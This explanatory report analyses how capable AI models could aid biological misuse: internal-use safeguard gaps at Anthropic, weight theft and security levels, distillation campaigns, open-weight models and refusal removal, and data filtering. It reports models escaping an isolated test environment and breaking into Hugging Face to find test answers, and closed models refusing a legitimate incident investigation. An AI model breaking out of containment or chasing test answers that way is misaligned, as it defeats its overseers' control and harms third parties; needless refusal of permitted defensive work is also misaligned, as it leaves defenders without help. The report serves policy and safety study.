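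Anthropic has a broader goal that it calls "eyes on everything". It intends to collect records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by both people and models. Mowshowitz reports only limited progress so far. The goal is also not binding. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic describes its published safety goals as ambitious but not as hard commitments.

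Central records also create a risk, because they would contain the most dangerous conversations that a company's testers have had. The people who can search them become another group of insiders with sensitive access, so the company would need to limit and record those searches too.

Anthropic has also introduced some controls on early access. Before giving most of its staff access to Model 2, it held an internal review and tried the model first in places with better controls. The review was much shorter than one for a public release and consisted mostly of discussions among senior people. Outside partners must now meet certain requirements before they run unreleased models without safeguards. The summer's incidents clearly showed the need for these requirements, but their value will depend on whether Anthropic checks that partners comply.

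Employees can sometimes help catch problems that automated checks miss, if they can report them without damaging their careers. In February 2026, Anthropic expanded the ways staff can report possible breaches of its safety policy, under rules that forbid retaliation. It also gave them a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. Contractors may be the first to notice that a safeguard is not working, so a similar channel for them would be useful.

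### Reporting on internal use

Outsiders know about these failures mainly because Anthropic chose to publish them. Its policy commits it to a risk report every three to six months, and the August report covered internal models as well as public ones. Anthropic said it disclosed the failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. According to The Next Web, no competitor has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic is unusually careless or unusually candid. Mowshowitz leans towards candour because he had expected mistakes at least as bad, but had not expected the company to reveal them all.

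A company that reports on itself can overlook a problem, as happened with the February report. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes rules for outside review of the company's risk reports. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a formal role in the company's governance, has been able to request such a review since April 2026. It did not request one for the August report.

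Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that report's misalignment section for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but it made no redactions. They did not review the section on biological weapons, where the human-feedback gap appears.

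A reviewer who sees only a company's report can test its reasoning but cannot find a group of users that the report leaves out. To find one, the reviewer would need a list of every way to reach the models and the safeguards on each, along with enough access to check the list against real traffic. The list would be sensitive, so companies would have good reason to share it only with a few trusted reviewers and publish only the conclusions.

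Public discussion of a model's risks may also come too late. Anthropic's policy requires it to publicly discuss the risks when it releases a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company broke this rule with Mythos Preview, because its launch partners had the model well before the public discussion appeared on April 7. Whether it broke the rule depends on what counts as a release. But if the duty to report begins only when a model reaches the public or a large group of customers, employees and contractors could be using it for weeks before anyone outside the company can assess the risk.

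## How likely is theft of a model's weights?

Stealing a model's weights is probably the hardest of the five routes. As of December 5, 2026, no leading developer had publicly confirmed that anyone had stolen the weights of one of its most capable models. Until recently, very few organisations had the skills to try, but AI is now making some of those skills available to more people.

### What a thief would gain

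A thief could remove the model's refusals and use it without a company monitoring the conversation, as someone who downloads an open-weight model can. Theft is attractive because the stolen model might be considerably better than an open-weight one.

To use stolen weights, a thief would need software that could run that particular model and enough hardware to hold it. Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte". A two-terabyte model would fill the memory of roughly a dozen of the specialised chips that data centres use for AI, so it would not run on an ordinary computer. But a company, a state or a well-funded criminal group could afford the hardware to run it for a small group of users, which is far less than a public service with millions of customers needs.

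A model would also stop improving once it was stolen, while the models that anyone can download would keep getting better. If the best open models are less than a year behind, as Bengio and colleagues estimated, the thief's advantage might not last long.

States with strong hacking services are the most likely to be able to both steal a model's weights and run the model. A rival AI company has the hardware and staff, but it would risk prosecution, and it can get some of the same abilities more easily through distillation. Criminal groups could run the model, but most would struggle to steal it. An insider with access to the weights might be able to copy them, but would probably need someone else's hardware to run the model. A lone individual planning an attack would probably be unable to steal the model or to run it.

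### How well developers protect the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, is the source of the terms usually used to discuss weight theft. It defines five security levels by the attackers that a system at each level could probably stop. The last column of the table compares these levels with the protection that Anthropic said in February 2026 it was aiming for.

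| RAND level | Attackers it should stop | Anthropic's stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Covered |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Covered |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Covers most criminal groups and unsophisticated insiders, but not sophisticated insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable hacking organisations, mainly states | Does not cover state programmes that specifically target the company |
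| 5 | Those organisations' top-priority operations | Not covered |

The comparison is approximate because Anthropic does not use RAND's levels. Its similar-sounding ASL-3 standard is a set of safeguards against both misuse and theft. Nevo and colleagues thought protecting against the most capable attackers would take much more investment over the following years.

In February, Anthropic said that its security should make theft difficult for most attackers. It excluded from this claim sophisticated insiders, state-backed attackers, and about ten non-state groups that have resources like a state's and can develop new attacks using software flaws nobody else knows about.

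Anthropic calls an insider "sophisticated" if they have lasting access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. An engineer with no special talent for hacking could therefore count as sophisticated. The exclusion covers more people than the word suggests, but it does not cover most of the company's staff and contractors.

To slow a thief down, Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems, which helps because the weights are so large. As an invented example, if only 50 gigabytes could leave each day, a two-terabyte file would take 40 days, and staff would have that long to notice. Other controls limit the damage from a single mistake. A second employee must approve access to the weights, and stolen credentials should not work from outside approved network locations.

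Anthropic's next risk report left the main exclusions in place. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company said that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop the attackers it excludes. Anthropic knows its own security much better than its competitors', so its claim about them is an informed opinion rather than a finding. The August report lists ten controls, but Anthropic withheld caveats on six of them without identifying which six. Doing so may keep useful information from attackers, but it also makes the controls hard for outsiders to assess.

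Anthropic expects its model weights to become harder to protect. It is adding computing capacity from several providers whose security varies, and each new site is another place to defend. The company also thinks models are improving faster than defences.

Mowshowitz considers the present security standard inadequate for a company with a model like Model 2, whose theft he thinks would be "extremely bad". Anthropic plans research projects on protection against the world's best-resourced attackers but does not yet have that protection. Former OpenAI employees have also warned about security at their company.

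### What the lack of a confirmed theft shows

People have stolen other AI secrets. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) recalls that US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer in 2024 with stealing trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. The case concerned the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, not model weights, but it shows that people with inside access may copy valuable AI files for a foreign company.

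The lack of a confirmed theft is fairly good evidence that nobody has stolen a leading model and openly released it, because researchers would probably recognise the model. It is much weaker evidence against secret theft, because a state would try to hide it and the developer might never notice.

Reporting rules help only with thefts that a company discovers. California law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*). In a framework document, Anthropic counts the unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as such an incident. Regulators might therefore hear about a theft fairly quickly, but the public might not.

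### How AI-assisted hacking changes the odds

In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic concluded that AI had removed much of the difference in labour and tools between state operations and individual hackers. It described a hacktivist, several criminals and a state espionage operator who each attacked multiple victims, in campaigns that Anthropic believes would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. In one case, the attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

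Most of those victims were probably easier targets than a leading AI company. But newer models are doing well against harder targets in tests. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that the two OpenAI models compromised a simulated company network in every completed run. However, the models' safeguards were off, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access.

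A thief would first have to get a strong hacking model without its safeguards, and would then face defenders trying to stop the attack. Even so, models have already broken into real systems. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that in July OpenAI models got out of a test environment that the company had considered highly isolated, then broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data. The models were looking for answers to a test for which OpenAI had deliberately reduced their refusals. On the way, they found and used a previously unknown software flaw.

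In its security claims, Anthropic defines the non-state groups it cannot reliably stop partly by their ability to exploit unknown flaws. It counted about ten such groups in February. If models can find these flaws, more groups could meet this definition without recruiting expert hackers.

Better hacking weakens some controls more than others. A model that finds software flaws may still have to move a very large file slowly or get a second employee's approval. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws first. This makes theft less likely than the test results alone might suggest, provided companies repair flaws quickly and notice suspicious activity.

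AI has probably made theft more likely, though nobody has published a good estimate of how much. The change is probably greatest for capable criminal groups. Leading states could already attempt such a theft, so AI mainly makes their work faster and cheaper.

### Would a state need a stolen model?

There is a good argument for worrying less about biological misuse after a theft. The states best able to steal a model already have scientists and laboratories, while the novices who would benefit most are unlikely to break into an AI company. Google DeepMind reasons this way in its safety framework, and Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are consistent with it. For models that could help people with basic training make known weapons, Anthropic recommends precautions against "opportunistic theft", a lower standard than protection against a determined state.

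If this argument is right, most of the danger to the public from a state's theft of a model would come from a later leak or sale. The theft itself would still matter for military and economic reasons, but it would not give novices access to the model.

Mowshowitz doubts that a capable programme gains so little. He thinks making the work much easier matters even if the programme could have finished it anyway. If a model shortened a five-year project to four years, the state might end up with the same weapon, but other countries would have a year less to discover the programme or prepare vaccines and treatments.

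In the five cases that Anthropic published in September, trained scientists with institutional backing went to some trouble to use Claude, which suggests that even experts want a good research assistant.

A stolen model would also offer privacy. Anthropic says researchers who used Claude inadvertently revealed secrets useful for defence. A state could avoid this by running a stolen model on its own computers, but it could do the same with an open-weight model or one it had developed itself. Theft would therefore help only to the extent that the stolen model was better than those alternatives.

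The argument is weakest for new weapons, where even experts may lack what they need. Anthropic accepts that AI could eventually help well-resourced groups with such work. According to Mowshowitz, its August report gives three estimates for weapons much worse than anything seen before:

- a 1% to 10% chance that a given well-resourced actor would attempt to design one;
- a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt would succeed;
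- a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone would use the resulting weapon, deliberately or by accident.

Multiplying these figures gives a chance between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. A stolen model would mainly affect the second estimate, the chance of success. If it doubled that estimate, the overall chance would also double. Mowshowitz thinks several of the figures are too low, and asks whether the success rate should depend on how much AI can help.

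For now, the argument that states would gain little from stealing a model is fairly strong for known weapons. It is less reliable where speed matters, and could fail for new weapons if models become able to replace scarce experts. Anthropic judged in September that Mythos 5.1 could not yet do this, which is reassuring about that model, but a thief could steal a different one.

### When a stolen model reaches other people

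A state would have good reasons to keep a stolen model secret, because releasing it would expose the theft and share the benefit with rivals. But states do not always manage to keep their secrets. In 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that researchers traced to the US National Security Agency. Within weeks, other attackers used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals and many other organisations.

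Criminals would have more reason to share a stolen model, since they could sell copies or charge people to use it. A paid service would especially help novices, who would not need the hardware or skill to run the model themselves. However, customers would have reason to worry that the seller was recording their questions or that the police were watching.

Anthropic thinks it unlikely that a stolen version of its model would become widely available, because the thief would have to get past the company's security and then distribute the model without the company noticing and shutting it down. The second part of this argument is more convincing for a paid service, which depends on servers that somebody can disconnect, than for a file that many people have already downloaded.

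Meta's LLaMA model shows how quickly weights can spread. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them publicly. This was a leak of a model Meta had already shared, not a break-in, and LLaMA was much less capable than today's leading models. But once the weights were public, Meta could not get all the copies back.

The risk from novices depends less on the chance of a theft than on the chance of a theft followed by a release or sale. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a state had a 5% chance of stealing a model in a given year and that 5% of such thefts led to a leak. The yearly chance of a leak would be 0.25%. If criminals had only a 1% chance of stealing the model but would sell it half the time, the yearly chance of a sale would be 0.5%. The criminals would be twice as likely as the state to make the model available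 to novices, despite being less likely to steal it.

The main reason for treating theft as a small biological risk is that the most capable thieves are states with little need for the model and little wish to share it. AI-assisted hacking could weaken this reason by giving similar abilities to groups that steal for money.

### Distillation as partial copying

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, lets a company copy some of a model's abilities without breaking into a data centre. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models because it is cheaper than developing every ability from scratch. The resulting model has its own weights and may be weaker than the original, especially on tasks the collected answers did not cover.

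In 2026, US developers reported several unauthorised campaigns to copy their models' abilities. On February 12, OpenAI told a congressional committee that the Chinese company DeepSeek had systematically copied the abilities of OpenAI's models, according to Fox News. The same day, Google said private companies had run campaigns that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to reproduce Gemini's reasoning.

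Anthropic made its first disclosure that month, and in September it described further campaigns by seven Chinese AI developers. The table gives the figures it published for five of them.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
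| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The figures cover different periods, so they cannot be used to compare how quickly the developers collected material. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic defines a successful distillation attack as one that uses at least roughly 10,000 transcripts and produces a real improvement in the copying model's abilities. Even Xiaomi's total is far above 10,000, although it counts exchanges, and an exchange may be only part of a transcript.

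US agencies have made similar accusations. MeriTalk reports that the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly warned on September 8 that six Chinese companies had targeted versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) adds that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about this. China has rejected the distillation claims, according to Shepard and Eastland's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*. The American companies have a commercial interest in the dispute, but their accounts are broadly consistent with one another and with the agencies' warning.

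The campaigns mainly targeted reasoning, programming and long tasks, but they could still affect biology. Anthropic found in its own research that a distilled model can help achieve dangerous biological capabilities even when the collected answers contain little biology. This is plausible because a model that reasons better can make more use of the biology it has already learned. Anthropic has not published enough detail for outsiders to tell how large the effect is.

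A distilled model does not automatically inherit the original model's safeguards along with these abilities. The other company would have to build its own classifier guard. The new model might learn some refusals from the answers it trains on, but its developer could leave those answers out of the training data or remove the refusals later. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* warns that such copies are unlikely to keep the safeguards. A responsible developer could still add new ones.

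Safeguards on the original model can limit what a distiller collects. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities but gave up after Anthropic's safeguards made the attempts less effective. It then turned to other American models that it considered less well protected. A classifier that blocks the most dangerous biological answers should have a similar effect, though it would not stop a distiller from collecting examples of general reasoning.

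Anthropic also summarises Claude's visible reasoning, which makes it less useful for training. ai.rud.is reports that when the company tested its defences by training models on transcripts, the defences clearly reduced the gains in programming and hacking, but the biology results were mixed. The August report described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them. Stricter account checks could also help, but Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access.

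Preventing distillation could make theft more attractive, because a company that can no longer copy a model through its public service has more to gain from stealing it. Anthropic lists this among the reasons that its weights may become harder to protect. Theft could also be more attractive when the public cannot use a model. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview by September, and Delaney and colleagues expect unreleased models to become more tempting targets if developers withhold their best ones.

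Distillation on this scale takes money, technical staff and a lot of computing power, so it is not a practical route for a novice, although a novice could benefit later if the company published its new model. In July 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that the US government had evidence that Moonshot had used distillation to build its latest model, Kimi K3, whose weights are public. If he is right, some of the abilities of closed American models can already be downloaded without anyone stealing their weights.

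## Do freely downloadable models make the other routes unnecessary?

Someone who can download a good enough model has little reason to steal one or to spend 50 hours looking for a jailbreak. An attacker would presumably take the easiest route that gives adequate help. If so, protecting a closed model reduces the risk only while that model is much more useful than the open-weight models anyone can download.

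The strength of this argument depends on the size of the gap in ability and where it falls relative to what a task requires. Suppose a model must score at least 60 on some invented scale to be of real help with a task. If the best open model scores 50 and the best closed model scores 70, the closed model's safeguards matter a great deal. If the open model scores 65, they make little difference to that task, even though the closed model is still ahead. Real tasks have no such sharp cut-off, but a small gap can still matter more than a large one, depending on where it falls.

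If open models catch up with closed ones after six months, good safeguards on closed models delay general access to each new ability by about that long. They don't prevent access permanently, but the delay may be long enough to improve other defences.

The argument also assumes that attackers compare their options carefully, and many people don't. The users who asked ChatGPT about biological weapons, for example, chose a service that can monitor them and close their accounts. Someone acting on impulse may give up when a familiar service refuses. A closed model's safeguards would therefore prevent some misuse even if an open model were just as good.

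The evidence from more skilled users is mixed. The scientists in Anthropic's five cases broke the company's rules to use Claude when they could have downloaded other models for free, so they presumably found Claude better or more convenient. But the operator of one reseller platform arranged for other companies' models to handle the biology questions that Claude would refuse.

### How far behind are open models?

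Government testers often measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by the age of the closed model that an open one can match. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated in spring 2026 that a leading open model from DeepSeek was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, performed about as well overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. Both estimates fall within the 6 to 12 months that *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites from earlier research.

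The gap may be smaller in hacking. The UK AI Security Institute found that the best open model trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. But the gap was still large on a harder test. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a newer open model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best US models and 11 for the previous leading open model.

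These figures cover general ability or hacking, and biology could be different. The most recent biology results come from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the US company Reflection AI published in November with its first open-weight model. Reflection ran 13 open models, including its own, through four written tests from SecureBio.

| Test | Experts' reference score | Best of the 13 open models |
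|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (text questions only) | 21.1% | 56.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31% | 61% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33% | 59.3% |
| World-Class Biology | 14% | 47.9% |

On the pathogen test, which covers practical laboratory knowledge, the lowest-scoring open model reached 48.3%. The models scored higher than the experts, even though the experts answered only questions suited to their specialities.

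On the virology test, the best open model scored between Claude Opus 4.6, from February, and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, which would put it only months behind closed models. The comparison is rough because Reflection used a newer version of the test and left out the 172 questions that need images, leaving 107. Closed models released since September may also be further ahead.

Two models with nearly equal scores on a written test can differ more in practice. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology test questions no longer reveal much about what new models can do, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risks. An open model could therefore come close on the total score but trail on those tasks.

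RAND has also tested several open models. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads its work on AI and biotechnology, calls the open models' capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. She adds that getting information out of a model is one small step among the many needed for an attack.

For the kind of knowledge these tests measure, an attacker would probably lose little by using an open model. Closed models' safeguards matter more for the hardest tasks and the newest abilities. They would matter even more if progress sped up, because open models six months behind closed ones would then trail them by more in ability.

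### Why open models' safeguards are easier to remove

Refusal training changes how a model responds but doesn't erase the information stored in its weights. Someone who has the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing. They can try as often as they like, and no provider can cut off their access.

In a test before the August 2025 release of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI reduced the larger model's refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero while keeping its general abilities (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). OpenAI used its own training methods, which few outsiders could match, but removing refusals may not take that much expertise. Guerra says RAND's team found it "pretty trivial and low-cost", and within reach of many capable actors.

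Only one person has to do the work, because they can then share the altered model with people who lack the skill. Refusals can also weaken by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that customising a model with ordinary, harmless data sometimes damages its safety training.

The developer is unlikely to notice misuse of a downloaded model, because the model can run entirely on the user's own computers and leave the developer no record.

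The largest open models need expensive hardware. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk from frontier open models lies mainly with well-resourced attackers, who can afford to run and alter them. This offers less reassurance about smaller models. One model in Reflection's comparison has about a quarter as many parameters as Reflection's own, and it also beat the experts' reference score on the pathogen test.

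An open model's refusals may still deter a casual user who downloads the original version. Reflection reports that its model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests across all subjects, while answering 81.5% of harmless ones. But developers differ in how much effort they put into refusals. CAISI found that the Chinese open models it tested answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the US models did. It scored the answers for compliance and detail, not accuracy, so the result doesn't show whether the Chinese models' answers were more useful. CAISI notes that its results are a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the open models, because it left their built-in refusals in place.

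### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

If refusals are easy to remove, a developer can try to limit what the model learns in the first place. Before training, an automated filter removes documents on dangerous areas of biology from the collected text. An attacker who later removed the model's refusals would still have to train it on the missing material.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) is the best-known test of this idea on language models. It compared models trained on filtered data with models trained on unfiltered data. The filtered models did poorly on questions that stood in for knowledge of biological threats, but kept their general abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the missing knowledge, which used 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), roughly the text of 2,500 books.

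These results are strong compared with those for other defences. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) presents a method of altering a finished model to make harmful training less effective. The method slowed such training but did not prevent it, and two older methods did about equally badly against the strongest attacks. By contrast, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which undoing data filtering took orders of magnitude more computation than undoing other safeguards.

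Partial filtering may achieve much less. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of material from several biology datasets that gpt-oss was trained on, and filtered out some hazardous text. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a similar OpenAI model trained on the full amount and found no substantial difference in biology performance, though they had expected the other model to do better. A model may learn a fact from only a few mentions, or infer it from related material, so a filter probably has to remove nearly everything on a subject.

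Filtering also does nothing about information that the user supplies later. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous material when the researchers included it with the question, so a user who already has the right document, or who connects the model to a search tool, can make up for some of the missing knowledge. How much this matters depends on the user. The computer-based trial by Scale AI and SecureBio gave tentative evidence that novices rely on models largely to find the right material, and filtering would take away some of that help. A trained biologist could find the papers unaided and use the model to analyse them.

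*Deep Ignorance* also tested much smaller models, with about 7 billion parameters compared with 501 billion for Reflection's. A larger model might be better at reconstructing what the filter removed, or quicker to relearn it.

The evidence is also less settled for *biological foundation models*, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The developers of one such model, Evo 2, trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. Other researchers then trained it on some of the missing data, and it gained a modest ability to analyse a human virus. Chan and colleagues reasonably conclude that filtering alone is not enough, but the experiment does not show that filtering failed completely. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering* points out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without filtering.

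A related technique might hinder legitimate scientists less. During training, the developer steers dangerous knowledge into a small part of the network, which it can delete before release. It could publish the reduced model openly and keep the complete one for vetted users, though it would have to protect the complete version from theft.

Developers may not adopt these methods without an outside incentive. *Open Technical Problems* notes that private companies have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for open models. A company that filters its data pays for the work and may end up with a model that is worse at some useful biology, while the public gets the benefit. Reflection's filtering dealt mainly with duplicates, personal data and sexual content, though the company says it will add filters for individual harms.

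### The case for openness

Open models have large benefits, including some for safety. Tse and colleagues explain that some research, such as work on how a model represents knowledge, requires direct access to the weights. Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims without relying on the access it chooses to grant. CAISI, for instance, could download Z.ai's model and test it on its own servers.

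Open models also suit organisations that cannot send data to an outside company. A hospital can keep patient records on its own machines, and a laboratory without a reliable internet connection can run a model locally. Researchers can adapt a model to a language or speciality that large companies neglect. People outside a few rich countries and companies gain more say over how the technology develops.

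An open letter of July 24, 2026, reproduced in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), makes these arguments. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by August 3. The letter argues that open weights lower costs, increase competition and keep customers from depending on a single supplier. It accepts that developers cannot control the weights after release, but urges policymakers not to respond with a ban or premature restrictions.

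The signatories also argue that closed models are not inherently safe, because attackers can break into the company, users can misuse the service, and staff can miss failures that outsiders would have caught. They add that if only a few companies control advanced AI, each becomes a single point of failure. Anthropic ran its contractor platforms without classifier guards for eleven months, which supports part of this argument because nobody outside the company could have found the gap.

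The signatories include Nvidia, Amazon and Meta, as well as Google and OpenAI, which sell access to closed models. Many of them stand to earn more from chips, cloud computing or software if good models are free. Anthropic, which did not sign, has the opposite interest because it makes its money from closed models. Both sides therefore have a commercial stake in the question, though that doesn't make either of them wrong.

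The letter's security argument is strongest for hacking. The letter says attackers will have advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability to find weaknesses and respond to attacks. Hugging Face has already used open models this way, to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Leading closed models had refused to help because their safeguards misclassified the investigation as an attack.

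Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes the systems that stopped one attack can prevent millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos, a critic, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A criminal group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences.

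That difference in speed could be much greater in biology. A software company can sometimes repair a flaw within hours, but distributing a vaccine to everyone takes far longer. In a reply to the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that sufficiently capable models might help people turn pandemic viruses into weapons quickly, while defending against them would take years even in the best case. He gave the example of Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines.

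The defensive half of Amodei's argument is well founded, since medicines take time to make and distribute however good the models are. The offensive half is less certain, because most novices in the 2025 laboratory trial could not finish even the core tasks with a model's help, though later models are more capable. Amodei also said testing should settle such questions. Anthropic wants safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed, rather than a ban on open models as a category.

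### Why irreversibility changes the decision

Closed models' safeguards also fail, but their developers can usually repair them. If a developer publishes a model's weights and later learns that the model is more dangerous than expected, the developer can only warn people.

Publishing a dangerous model is therefore a worse mistake than withholding a harmless one, because the company can't reverse it. A company that keeps a harmless model closed for six months can still publish it afterwards, although scientists and small businesses lose out in the meantime. This is a good reason to wait when the tests are inconclusive, provided that someone is using the time to get better evidence. Otherwise the delay can become a permanent ban in practice.

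A published model can also become more useful to an attacker as other technology improves. Chan and colleagues explain that a model can become more capable when combined with software that lets it plan its work and use outside tools. Developers therefore have to judge what people might do years later with the model and tools that do not yet exist.

For these reasons, Tse and colleagues recommend more cautious thresholds for open models than for closed ones with the same abilities. Account checks and monitoring can reduce some of the risk from a closed model, but an open model's developer has to be confident that it is safe before release. Their framework has some credibility with supporters of openness because Z.ai, a leading developer of open models, helped to write it, but it is voluntary and a competitor could ignore it.

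### How both sides use marginal risk

Supporters of a release usually argue that the model would add little to what people can already download. Reflection rated its model's effect on biological risk as "Limited", meaning it made no material difference compared with similar open models. Meta reasoned similarly in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), judging that openly releasing a programming model was unlikely to increase the risk of catastrophic harm from biological or chemical weapons.

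Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as capable in biology as they could, to estimate what a skilled attacker with a budget in the millions of dollars could achieve with it. They compared the altered model with three leading open models and a helpful-only version of OpenAI's closed o3 model. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the rest. It generally did slightly better than the other open models. The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability.

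Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open models the same extra training, so the comparison probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead over them. This strengthens the case that its release added little. The comparison with o3 is harder to interpret. They used o3 as an upper limit on what an attacker could get by jailbreaking a closed model. If o3's safeguards prevented sustained misuse, an attacker could not have got that much help from it, and a downloadable model of similar ability would have added more than the scores suggest.

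The two sides mostly disagree about which baseline to use. Supporters tend to compare a new model with the best one already available. Critics point out that each release raises the baseline for the next. If every new model raised an attacker's chance of success by 5% relative to the previous one, 15 releases would roughly double it. A developer could honestly describe each release as a small change, even though nobody had decided to accept the total increase.

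Comparing the newest model with a fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI, would show the total risk added by AI. But it would also attribute to that model risks that earlier releases had already created. Holding it back would do little good if its predecessors were nearly as capable. A sensible assessment would report both the total and the increase since the last model, because the increase helps developers decide whether to release a model, while the total shows whether society needs better protection.

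Marginal risk can also be a strong reason against a release, because the first open model to cross a dangerous threshold would add a great deal of risk and later models of similar ability would add much less. One careless developer could therefore remove most of the benefit of everyone else's caution. Opponents of national restrictions conclude that a country imposing them would lose the benefits of openness while its adversaries downloaded a foreign model. Supporters of testing reply that this is a reason to agree on common rules before any developer crosses the threshold. Both arguments are reasonable, and which is stronger depends largely on whether developers in other countries would cooperate.

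Companies with closed models could argue for weakening their own safeguards because people can get similar help from a downloaded model. That would be a fair reason to block fewer legitimate scientists from information that open models already provide reliably, but a poor reason to relax protection for abilities that open models still lack.

All these uses of marginal risk depend on good tests of open models, including tests of what attackers could modify them to do. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four evaluation practices suited to open release and reviewed 37 model families published between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none. Without such tests, a claim that a release adds little risk may still be true, but outsiders have little reason to be confident in it.

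## Which defences work whatever route is taken?

Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, but its advice alone is not enough to carry out an attack. An attacker would also need materials, equipment, a place to work and practical skill, and would have to keep the project secret until the end. Each of these needs gives other people a chance to notice or stop the attacker. Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks failed even though it had money, premises and scientists.

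Defences at these later stages do not depend on how the attacker got a model's help. A company that sells synthetic DNA can refuse a suspicious order from a customer who jailbroke a chatbot, stole a model or never used AI. In the formula for added risk, such refusals lower both *P*<sub>with</sub> and *P*<sub>otherwise</sub>. If screening stopped half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, both chances would halve, and so would the difference between them, which would halve the added risk on every route. Vaccines and well-prepared hospitals also help on every route, because they reduce *H*, the harm a successful attack would cause.

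However, AI could weaken some of these defences. In RAND's podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), Steph Guerra lists three dangers: AI could make biological weapons easier to acquire, help people bypass the controls on materials, and help them design weapons not found in nature. Help with bypassing controls would raise *P*<sub>with</sub> without changing *P*<sub>otherwise</sub>. Physical controls therefore need regular testing and repair, just as a classifier guard does.

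### RAND's nine measures

In August 2026 Guerra and her colleagues published a strategy for preventing AI-enabled biological attacks. They assessed what different kinds of attacker could do at each step from the first idea to a finished weapon, then how various safeguards could slow an attacker down (summary reprinted in Homeland Security Newswire, *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*). RAND's announcement (2026) describes nine measures in four groups.

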